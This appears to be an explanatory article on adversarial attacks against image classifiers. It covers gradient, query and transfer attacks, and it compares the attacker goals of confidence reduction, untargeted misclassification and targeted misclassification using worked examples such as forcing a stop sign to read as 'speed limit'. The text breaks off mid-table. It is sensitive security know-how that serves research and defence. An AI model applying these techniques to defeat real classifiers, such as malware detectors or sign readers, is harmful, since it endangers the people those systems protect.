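# Confidence reduction, untargeted misclassification and targeted misclassification in attacks on image classifiers

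## What an image classifier outputs and how an attacker can change it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers set the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, by training the network on labelled pictures. Companies and governments use classifiers to read road signs, screen uploads and check faces against identity documents, so some people have a motive to make one fail.

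An attacker who can tamper with such a system still has to choose what effect to have on the classifier's output. The attacker can reduce the classifier's confidence in a correct answer, cause any wrong answer, or cause a particular wrong answer. The intended effect is the attack's payload, which many papers call the "adversarial goal". All of these payloads change the same few numbers, which are the network's final outputs.

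### From pixels to a label

In the tutorial *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye runs a photograph of a cat through Inception v3, a network trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. The photograph is 299 pixels wide and 299 high, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 268,203 numbers in total. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255 in the image file. Athalye's code divides them by 255, so that they range from 0 to 1, and feeds them to the network.

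Out come 1,000 raw scores, one per label. These are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and it means little except next to the other logits. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of label $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

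Suppose there were only three labels, with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "guacamole". Softmax gives 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding ten to every logit would leave these percentages as they are, because only the differences count: "cat" leads "dog" by 2, so its probability is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large. (Whether a network that outputs 87% is right 87% of the time is a separate matter, which researchers call calibration.)

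### The margin and the decision boundary

The logit margin is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up, which is 2 in the toy case. When the margin is zero, the two labels tie. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines the decision boundary between two labels as the set of inputs where their scores tie, and an image's distance from the boundary as the smallest displacement that produces a tie. Every possible 299-by-299 picture can be treated as a point in a space with 268,203 dimensions, which the boundaries divide into regions, each with its own label.

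So there are two quantities that people call a margin, a gap in scores and a distance in image space, and it's easy to slide from one to the other. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance. An approximation in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* makes the reason visible:

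$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\|\nabla z_i - \nabla z_j\|}$$

The numerator is the gap in scores, and the denominator is how steeply that gap changes as the pixels change. If the gap changes steeply enough, an image with a wide gap can be very close to a boundary.

In networks trained to resist attack, the two margins do tend to be correlated. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, found correlations of up to 0.86 on two standard sets of small images, though two of the networks they tested had much lower correlations. They doubt that an image's distance from the boundary is informative in fragile networks, since every image lies close to a boundary. High confidence from an ordinary network is therefore poor evidence that its answer is hard to change.

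### Small changes, and how to measure them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed how close the boundaries lie by making hard-to-see changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had classified correctly. Every altered AlexNet photograph in the paper was classified as "ostrich". They named such pictures adversarial examples, and the change that turns an ordinary picture into one is an adversarial perturbation.

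The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size, so random noise is much less damaging than an attacker's perturbation. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable to people, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

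The size of the change still has to be measured, if only to rule out attackers who paste in a photograph of a different object, such as an ostrich. Most work uses one of two norms, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to the image under the stated norm.

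An L-infinity budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change each of the cat's 268,203 values by up to two brightness levels. Nobody would notice, yet if every value changes by that much, the L2 size of the change is about 4.1. Changing a single greyscale pixel from black to white has an L2 size of only 1, but its L-infinity size is also 1, the largest possible. Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared by their numbers alone. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

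*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why a change of two brightness levels can be enough, using a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The attacker raises each value by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where the weight is negative. Every change raises the score, and the total increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. For a picture the size of the cat and $\epsilon = 2/255$, the increase is about $2{,}100m$. Neural networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same method to work.

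Images are easier to attack at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to a range of resolutions and found that an attacker needs less distortion as resolution rises. They leave open whether high-dimensional geometry or the way people build networks causes this.

### Following the gradient

An attacker who knows the whole network, including its weights, has white-box access and can compute gradients. A gradient here is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving how fast some chosen quantity would change if that value increased slightly. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) surveys attacks that keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to adjust the picture.

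The quantity is usually the loss, the same error score that training tries to bring down. For classifiers that is normally the cross-entropy, $-\log p$ of the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues take one big step along the sign of its gradient (the fast gradient sign method). The standard stronger attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the yardstick for testing defences. It goes like this:

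1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed outside the budget or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Athalye runs this on the cat with a budget of 2/255, 100 steps and "guacamole" as the target label. The code uses the gradient itself, where Mądry and colleagues use its sign. It prints the loss at intervals, and the loss converts directly into a probability. The probability of "guacamole" is about 1.5% around step 10. It reaches 56% by step 20, which makes "guacamole" the top label, and 97% by step 30. The run ends at 99%, and the picture still looks exactly like the original cat.

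Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, but gradient steps don't produce whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the values at the end. Their perturbations are so small that rounding can make the attack fail, and when it does, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjecture, without proof, that no method relying on gradients alone will do significantly better than PGD. Measuring a network's robustness accurately can take many more steps than Athalye's 100. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a figure of up to thousands of iterations.

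### Attacking from outside

Most attackers can't read the classifier's weights. With black-box access, they can at best submit images and see the output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts these query attacks by what the system returns.

If the classifier returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, sending the picture again and measuring how much the score moved. ZOO, which *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists among the best-known query attacks, uses this idea. Estimating one full gradient for the cat photograph one pixel value at a time would take more than 268,000 queries, so researchers have put much of their effort into reducing the number. NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

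If the system returns only a label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack does this with a random walk, discarding the steps that fail. However, an attacker who only wants to lower the confidence cannot directly measure whether it has fallen.

There is also a way to attack with no queries at all. The attacker trains or downloads another network, the surrogate, makes adversarial images on it with full white-box access, and tries them on the real target. Success on a model other than the one an image was made on is called transfer, and it is patchy. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made images from 1,000 photographs on a network called ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and counted how often other networks gave any wrong label:

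| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |

VGG-16 is an older network of broadly the same type as ResNet-50, while ViT is a transformer, with a quite different design. Taking more steps makes the attack nearly perfect against the surrogate but less effective against other models, presumably because the extra steps fit the image to quirks of the surrogate. Methods designed for transfer do much better. One of those in the benchmark, GRA, reaches 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that known black-box attacks, including transfer attacks, come with no guarantee of success.

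### Delivery and payload

All of these attacks alter the picture that goes into a trained network, which security researchers call evasion. NIST also lists other methods, in which an attacker can poison some of the training data or gain access to the model and change its weights directly. The choice of method doesn't determine what the network will then do.

Researchers have long distinguished an attacker's goal from the means of attack. Papernot and colleagues chart the attacker's goals on one axis and knowledge on the other. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2019 scheme that has "targeted or untargeted" as one heading and "poisoning or evasion" as another. But the two are easily confused. NIST first describes evasion as changing a sample's classification to a class the attacker chooses, which covers only targeted misclassification. A page later,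 it includes attacks that aim for any wrong class.

The gradient step shows the separation most plainly. Write it as

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \alpha \nabla g(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\alpha$ the step size, "clip" the pulling-back in step 4, and $g$ whatever the attacker wants to raise. The photograph, network, budget and loop can all stay as they were while $g$ changes.

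Setting $g = \log p_{\text{guacamole}}$ makes the classifier label the cat as guacamole, as in Athalye's run. Setting $g = -\log p_{\text{cat}}$ moves the picture away from "cat" and towards whatever label is easiest to reach. Changing the label and the sign therefore turns a targeted attack into an untargeted one. Published descriptions of the same one-step method differ in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues add the gradient of the loss on the true label, while Carlini and Wagner subtract the gradient of the loss on a target label.

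To lower the confidence while keeping the label, the attacker can use $g = -(m - 0.1)^2$, where $m$ is the logit of "cat" minus the highest other logit. The steps now reduce $m$ when it is above 0.1 and increase it when it is below. At $m = 0.1$, the classifier still answers "cat", with a confidence of at most 52.5%.

Writing that objective in logits helps because softmax is almost flat when a network assigns one class a probability near 1, so small pixel changes barely alter the probabilities. For one probability-based objective, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial image.

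The plain loss on the true label is unsuitable for an attacker who only wants to make the classifier doubtful. *Stop Walking in Circles!* notes that any incorrect label at full confidence maximises this loss. A picture that changes smoothly from a confident "cat" to a confident something else has to cross the decision boundary, where the two leading labels tie and neither can have more than half the probability. The attacker has to stop just short of that boundary, but the plain loss includes nothing to stop the picture there.

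## Four attack goals and how they relate

Papernot and colleagues list four possible goals for an attacker: confidence reduction, misclassification, targeted misclassification and source/target misclassification. Microsoft and NIST both reused the list in 2019, but Microsoft changed some of the meanings. Other researchers were already using "targeted" to mean something else. The definitions therefore need to be settled before anyone can say which goal is harder to achieve.

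### The four definitions

The original paper describes each goal in one sentence of plain English, and the table restates them as conditions. Here $x$ is a genuine image that the classifier labels correctly, $y$ is its true label, and $x'$ is the image the attacker submits. $C(x')$ is the label the classifier assigns to $x'$, $p_y(x')$ is the probability it gives the true label, and $t$ is a wrong label the attacker chose in advance.

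| Payload | Required output | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | $C(x') = y$ and $p_y(x') \le \tau$ | A genuine picture, changed by at most $\epsilon$ |
| Untargeted misclassification | $C(x') \neq y$ | A genuine picture, changed by at most $\epsilon$ |
| Targeted misclassification | $C(x') = t$ | Anything, including noise |
| Source/target misclassification | $C(x') = t$ | A genuine picture, changed by at most $\epsilon$ |

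The first row adds two things to the original wording. One is the threshold $\tau$. Without it, a fall in confidence from 81% to 80% would count as a success. A sensible attacker sets $\tau$ just below the confidence at which the surrounding system stops acting on a prediction, which engineers call abstention.

The other addition is the requirement that the label stay the same. Papernot and colleagues mention only lower confidence, "thereby introducing class ambiguity". But if the classifier starts out more than 50% sure of the right label, any misclassification lowers that label's probability, because only the top label can have a probability above 50%. Without the requirement, nearly every successful misclassification would also count as a confidence reduction, and the term would stop being useful.

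For misclassification, Papernot and colleagues require the output to differ from the "original class", which is the true class only if the classifier was right to begin with. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that many papers require a correct starting prediction, while some count any change of label. The choice affects the reported numbers. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who needs any wrong label already has one for the other 20% of pictures. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the condition in the table, $C(x') \neq y$.

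Targeted and source/target misclassification differ only in where the attacker starts. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. In targeted misclassification, the attacker creates speckles that the network classifies as a digit. In source/target misclassification, the attacker adds a few speckles to an existing image of one digit so that the network classifies it as another.

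Most later authors dropped the distinction between targeted and source-target misclassification, because nearly all of their attacks start from a genuine picture. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, define a targeted attack as a source-target misclassification. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues themselves noted in *SoK*, their 2018 survey of machine-learning security, that the literature calls source-target misclassification "targeted". Papers also differ on what the source is. In the 2015 definition it is one specific input, while Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe it as a class, so the attacker might want any stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign.

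### An older meaning of "targeted"

Research on attacking classifiers is older than research on attacking neural networks. Much of the early work concerned spam filters, which have only two labels, so researchers didn't need a term to distinguish one wrong label from another. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, trace the usual taxonomy of that period to a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues. In that taxonomy, an attack is targeted or indiscriminate depending on which inputs the attacker cares about. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) gives the example of a targeted attack in which a spammer wants one specific email to pass as legitimate. A spammer who wants a wide range of emails to get through is closer to the indiscriminate end.

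Researchers needed a second term when they applied the taxonomy to classifiers with many labels, and *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced "error specificity". An error is specific if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and generic if any wrong class will do. Biggio and Roli adopt the term and explain in a footnote that they don't call specific errors "targeted" because that word already had another meaning.

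The two questions are independent, so they give four combinations:

| | The attacker wants one particular wrong label | Any wrong label will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular inputs** | The stop sign at one junction comes out as "speed limit" | The stop sign at one junction comes out as anything but "stop" |
| **Any input** | Every sign in town comes out as "speed limit" | Every sign in town comes out wrong |

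Barreno and colleagues would call the whole top row targeted, while most current papers on images would use the term for the whole left column. Only the top-left case is targeted under both definitions.

Biggio and Roli's scheme describes misclassification more clearly than the four-goal list does, but it does not cover confidence reduction. Both values of error specificity apply only to attacks that cause an error, and lowering confidence without changing the label does not cause one.

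### Microsoft's random noise and false alarms

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft's guidance for security reviews of products that use machine learning. It treats the four goals as variants of a single threat, adversarial perturbation. Its "targeted misclassification" keeps the original sense, in which the attacker's input belongs to no legitimate class and may look like noise to a person. Its source/target variant is also close to the original, but the other two variants fit the original definitions less well.

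In untargeted misclassification, the attacker accepts any label except the right one, but usually calculates the perturbation as carefully as in any other attack. Marshall and colleagues call this "random misclassification". They define it correctly, but their claim that it generally involves injecting random noise into the data is misleading. Random noise works poorly for this purpose, as Szegedy and colleagues showed with handwritten digits.

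The guidance cites Wei and colleagues for the sentence about noise. But they define an untargeted attack as one with no specific target class, and they warn that adding random perturbations is inefficient and has a low success rate.

In the same sentence, Marshall and colleagues also write, oddly, that the noise makes the correct classification less likely "in the future". Altering a picture affects the classifier's answer for that picture but leaves the weights unchanged, so the next picture gets the same answer as before. Future answers change only if the system later trains on the altered data, which is poisoning. Almost the same sentence makes more sense earlier in the guidance, where it appears in a list of example attacks on training data.

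The entry on confidence reduction rightly includes inputs that lower the confidence of a correct classification, but it also includes large numbers of false positives meant to overwhelm administrators with fraudulent alerts. A false positive is a misclassification by the definitions above, because the system has classified something harmless as an attack. The alerts may well carry high confidence too, since Marshall and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable from real ones.

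Confidence reduction can even reduce the number of alarms. *SoK* describes an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only when its confidence is above a threshold, so an attacker who lowers its confidence in correct detections causes fewer alarms. In a system that sends every doubtful case to a human reviewer, the same payload would create much more work. Marshall and colleagues seem to have grouped the two attacks because both can overwhelm people, but that depends on the surrounding system, not the classifier's output.

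Security researchers call it an integrity violation when an attacker gets the system to produce wrong results, and an availability violation when legitimate users can no longer use it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) counts a high number of errors, including false positives, as an availability violation if they disrupt normal operation. Microsoft's flood of false alarms belongs in this category.

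The four goals do not map neatly onto integrity and availability. *SoK* discusses reduced confidence under both. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft, list all four goals under integrity, but add that availability violations may involve the same reductions and misclassifications. On their account, the difference is whether the output becomes unusable. They also distinguish the four, as consequences of an attack, from the attacker's intentions, because the defences partly determine the outcome. For example, an attacker who wants the classifier to output "speed limit" and gets "yield" has still caused a misclassification, although the targeted attack failed.

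NIST withdrew that draft in 2023, when a new taxonomy replaced it. The index in the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), assigns an identifier to each type of attack. Evasion has an identifier, under integrity violations, and so does black-box evasion, but none of the four goals has one. A security team that files incidents by these identifiers would give the same code to a stop sign that a car classifies as "speed limit" and to one that it classifies as "yield".

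### Why a wrong label implies a loss of confidence

The goals have an order of difficulty, and part of it follows from the definitions alone. A picture that the classifier labels $t$ is also a picture that it labels wrongly. Every source/target success is therefore an untargeted success, but not the other way round. If $r_t$ is the smallest change that produces label $t$, and $r_{\text{any}}$ is the smallest that produces any wrong label, then

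$$r_{\text{any}} = \min_{t \neq y} r_t$$

and an untargeted attack never needs a larger budget than a targeted one. Wei and colleagues put the difference in terms of probabilities. The untargeted attacker only has to lower the original label, while the targeted attacker has to raise one particular label above all the others.

Confidence reduction needs a different argument because the picture must keep its correct label, so a misclassified picture does not qualify. Suppose the attacker has found a misclassified picture within the budget. Gradually blending the original into it traces a straight line through image space, from a picture the classifier labels correctly to one it labels wrongly. The logits of an ordinary network change continuously with the pixels, so the line must cross the decision boundary, where the top labels tie and each has a probability of at most one half. Just before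 the first crossing, the classifier still gives the right label, with a confidence at most slightly above one half.

Every blend is at least as close to the original as the misclassified picture is, so it also fits the budget. It follows that wherever an attacker can change the label, the same attacker can cut the confidence to about one half while leaving the label alone. In symbols,

$$r_{1/2} \le r_{\text{any}} \le r_t$$

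where $r_{1/2}$ is the smallest change that brings the confidence down to about one half.

An attacker who sees only labels, not confidence scores, can use this argument to find a tie. The attacker blends any misclassified picture half and half with the original and submits the result. If the label is right, the next blend is closer to the misclassified picture, and if it is wrong, the next is closer to the original. Each query halves the remaining interval, so twenty queries locate a tie to within about a millionth of the distance between the two pictures (less precisely once an image file has rounded the pixel values). The confidence at the tie is about one half or less.

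The inequality can fail when a classifier's scores don't change continuously with the image. Some systems compress the picture or round its values heavily before classifying it, and their scores can jump from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one.

### A stop sign with two dials

A small example shows how the costs can compare. Suppose a classifier knows three road signs, and an attacker can alter a picture of a stop sign in two independent ways, by amounts $a$ and $b$. The logits are:

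- stop: $4$
- yield: $2.5 + 5a$
- speed limit: $5b$

The size of the change is the straight-line distance $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. In the clean picture, $a$ and $b$ are zero, and softmax gives "stop" a probability of 0.81, "yield" 0.18 and "speed limit" 0.01.

An attacker who wants any wrong label aims for "yield" because it needs the smallest change. "Yield" is 1.5 behind "stop" and gains 5 for every unit of $a$, so the two tie at $a = 0.30$. "Speed limit" is 4 behind and ties with "stop" only at $b = 0.80$. To reduce the confidence in "stop" to 0.60, the attacker goes only about two thirds of the way towards "yield".

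| Payload | Smallest change | Stop | Yield | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence down to 0.60, label kept | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Any wrong label | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Confidence down to 0.40, label kept | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "Speed limit" | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The last three rows describe exact ties. In practice, the attacker would stop just past the tie or just short of it.

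Three of the rows come in the expected order, at 0.21, 0.30 and 0.80. The exception is reducing the confidence to 0.40 while keeping the label, which takes a change of 0.73, well over twice what it takes to change the label. This is because "yield" can have a probability of at most 0.40 if "stop" is to stay in first place at 0.40. The remaining 0.20 has to go to "speed limit", which starts far behind, so the attacker has to carry out most of a second attack as well as the first.

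If the label can switch, a smaller change of only about 0.38 pushes the probability of "stop" below 0.40, and the classifier then outputs "yield" with a confidence of 0.59. An attacker's success rate at "reducing confidence below 0.4" therefore means little unless the researcher says whether the label had to stay the same.

The same reasoning works for any number of labels. When the top label has probability $c$, no other label can have more than $c$. A correct answer with confidence below one half therefore needs at least two other labels with substantial probability, one below one third needs at least three, and one at 10% needs at least nine. With $K$ labels, the top label's confidence can't fall below $1/K$. In the example, this minimum is one third, and reaching it requires a three-way tie. That takes a change of about 0.85, which is larger than the change needed to force "speed limit".

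So the order holds for confidence reduction down to about one half. Below that, lowering the classifier's confidence while keeping its label correct can be harder than causing a misclassification.

### Which attack is "stronger"?

Carlini and Wagner leave untargeted attacks out of their study, calling them "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) call targeted attacks "much weaker". In *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, Lindqvist (2021) presents these statements as conflicting and runs an experiment to settle the question.

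The order of difficulty resolves most of the conflict. Carlini and Wagner compare what attackers can do, and an attacker who can force any chosen label can also cause some wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues compare success rates, which are lower for harder tasks, so the harder attack looks weaker. In the road-sign example, an attacker with a budget of 0.50 succeeds at untargeted misclassification but fails to get "speed limit". Getting "speed limit" requires a budget of at least 0.80, which is also enough to get "yield".

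The scores come from a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017. Teams submitted programs to alter 5,000 secret pictures within L-infinity budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. The teams did not know which classifiers others would submit as defences. An untargeted program scored a point whenever a defence misclassified a picture, while a targeted program scored only if the defence gave the label that the organisers had assigned as the target. The team TSAIL won both attack categories, with 0.78 of the possible score for untargeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted attacks.

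Poor transfer partly explains the gap. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed them at a few widely used networks and relied on the defending teams having built on those. The contest is good evidence that targeted attacks on unknown classifiers were hard in 2017, but it does not contradict Carlini and Wagner, who assumed full access to the network.

Kurakin and colleagues also computed a worst-case score for each untargeted program, defined as its success against the defence that resisted it best. The highest was 0.34. They report that every targeted program had a worst-case score of zero, so each failed completely against at least one defence. Lindqvist takes this as a finding about "worst-case targeted attacks", but appears to have confused the contest's worst case, which is the toughest defence, with Carlini and Wagner's, which is the target label that is hardest to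 reach.

Lindqvist's own experiment used small networks for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and for handwritten digits. The targeted attacks aimed at randomly chosen wrong labels. The table gives the accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10, where the network scored 84.3% without any attack:

| Attack method | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 84.0% | 8.5% |
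| Projected gradient descent | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| One gradient-sign step | 46.4% | 17.6% |

Lindqvist concludes that targeted attacks are much weaker, but remaining accuracy measures untargeted success. It is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly, so it doesn't show whether a wrong label was the one the attacker chose. The top row is also hard to believe. Carlini and Wagner reported that their targeted attacks succeeded on 100% of images, and a successful targeted attack leaves the classifier wrong. An accuracy of 84.0% means the attack changed almost nothing. With a setting meant to produce more confident errors, the targeted version left the network at 85.7%, more accurate than with no attack. Something in the set-up probably failed, and the row provides little evidence about targeted attacks in general.

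How much harder a targeted attack is than an untargeted one depends on the target. In the road-sign example, forcing "yield" requires a change of 0.30, the same as forcing any wrong label, because "yield" is the nearest wrong label. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a random one, which in this example would require changes of 0.30, 0.80 and, on average, 0.55. If a paper reports only "targeted success", the result could be for any of these three choices of target.

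Targeted attacks can also be stronger as a way of searching for any wrong label, because gradient methods don't always find the smallest change that works. An attacker can run a separate targeted attack for each wrong label and keep the best result. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate version of this approach. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared untargeted attacks that restart five times with attacks aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, using networks with built-in defences. The targeted versions did better except on handwritten digits, and the paper's standard test suite, AutoAttack, favours them. The goal in that test is still untargeted misclassification, since any wrong label counts.

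Targeted misclassification is harder for an attacker than untargeted misclassification, so robustness to it is easier for a defence to achieve. A network that resists every untargeted attack within a given budget also resists every targeted one, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) examines a defence whose designers claimed robustness only to targeted attacks.

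### Cases that strain the scheme

**Classifiers with two labels.** If the only labels are "malware" and "harmless", each input has just one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted misclassification are the same. The attacker can still choose the direction of the error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that someone defending a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. With two labels, a correct answer can't have a confidence below one half, so there are no cases in which lowering confidence is harder than causing an error.

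Many two-label systems also act on a threshold other than one half. For example, a detector might block a file only when it is at least 90% sure the file is malware. If an attacker lowers that confidence from 95% to 85%, the top label is still "malware", but the detector no longer blocks the file. This is confidence reduction if the output is taken to be the label, and misclassification if it is taken to be the decision to block. Both descriptions are correct, but a test report has to use one of them.

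**Unrecognisable images.** Papernot and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who made images that people can't recognise but that a network labels with confidence. The network labelled one image of noise a television. Such an image has no true label $y$ and no original $x$, so only one of the four conditions in the first table, $C(x') = t$, still has meaning. Papernot and colleagues kept targeted misclassification separate from source/target misclassification to cover this case. The order of difficulty doesn't apply either, because there is no perturbation to measure. A classifier with no "none of these" option will give noise a wrong label whatever the attacker does, so the attacker's achievement is choosing the label or getting the network to assign it high confidence.

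An attacker may also want to raise the confidence of a prediction without changing its label, which is called an overconfidence attack. This is most useful when the prediction is already wrong, because a low-confidence error might be sent to a human reviewer. The condition is $C(x') = C(x)$ with the probability of that label at or above some threshold. None of the four goals covers this attack, and the blending argument doesn't apply either, because the attacker is moving away from the decision boundary. In the road-sign example, raising the confidence in "stop" from 0.81 to 0.90 takes a change to the input of about 0.17, but we can't infer from this how large a change would be needed to alter the label.

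Attackers can also make a classifier assign a wrong label with high confidence. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, $\kappa$ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others. With $\kappa = 0$, forcing "speed limit" requires a perturbation of size 0.80 and only brings its logit level with the highest of the others. With $\kappa = 2$, it requires a perturbation of size 1.20, and the classifier outputs "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.86. Targeted attacks reported in two papers may therefore have achieved quite different results.

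Some systems return the $k$ most probable labels and leave the choice to the user. An untargeted attacker then has to push the true label off the list, while a targeted attacker only has to get the target label onto it. Increasing $k$ therefore makes untargeted attacks harder and targeted attacks easier.

With $k = 2$, the order in the road-sign example reverses, and the targeted attack needs the smaller change. To remove "stop" from the top two, the attacker must raise both rivals above it, which takes a change of size about 0.85. To get "speed limit" into the top two, the attacker only has to move it past "yield". Lowering "yield" and raising "speed limit" ($a = -0.25$, $b = 0.25$) does this with a change of size about 0.35. A targeted success no longer implies an untargeted one, because "stop" and "speed limit" can both be in the top two.

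## Confidence reduction: the label stays and the certainty goes

Confidence reduction has no effect on a system that outputs only the label. But many systems also use the confidence to decide whether to act automatically or ask a person, and the attack can seriously disrupt these systems without changing any label.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. In symbols,

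$$P(y = k \mid p_k(x) = c) = c$$

where $k$ is the label the classifier outputs, $y$ is the true label and $c$ is any level of confidence.

Few pictures in a test set get a confidence of exactly 80%, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 80% to 85%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that are correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of pictures in each bin:

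$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures, $n_m$ is the number in bin $B_m$, and "acc" and "conf" are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 pictures get a confidence of 0.95, and the classifier is right about 570 of them, or 95%, so that bin has no gap. The other 400 get a confidence of 0.65, but the classifier is right about only 220, or 55%, which leaves a gap of 0.10. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

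Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, point out that ECE varies with the number of bins, and that overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out when they share a bin. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A classifier that gives 76% confidence for every picture and is right 76% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

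### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

Operators usually set a confidence threshold to decide which answers to check. The system acts on predictions above it and abstains on the rest. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, measure how well this works using coverage, the share of pictures the system acts on, and selective risk, the error rate among those pictures. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident predictions are more often correct, also lowers selective risk. In their example, a small network called ResNet18 is wrong about 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures. If it abstains on the least confident fifth, it is wrong about 0.5% of the rest.

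A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better. Galil and El-Yaniv multiply it by 1,000 for readability. The AURC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so an attacker who lowered every score by the same proportion would spoil the calibration of a well-calibrated classifier but leave its AURC unchanged.

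A system with a fixed threshold depends on the values too. Suppose a classifier labels 950 out of 1,000 pictures correctly, and the system acts alone whenever the confidence is at least 0.8. An attacker can now lower the confidence of all the correct predictions below 0.8, raise that of all the wrong ones above it, or do both:

| | Acts alone, right | Acts alone, wrong | Refers to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
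| No attack | 900 | 5 | 95 |
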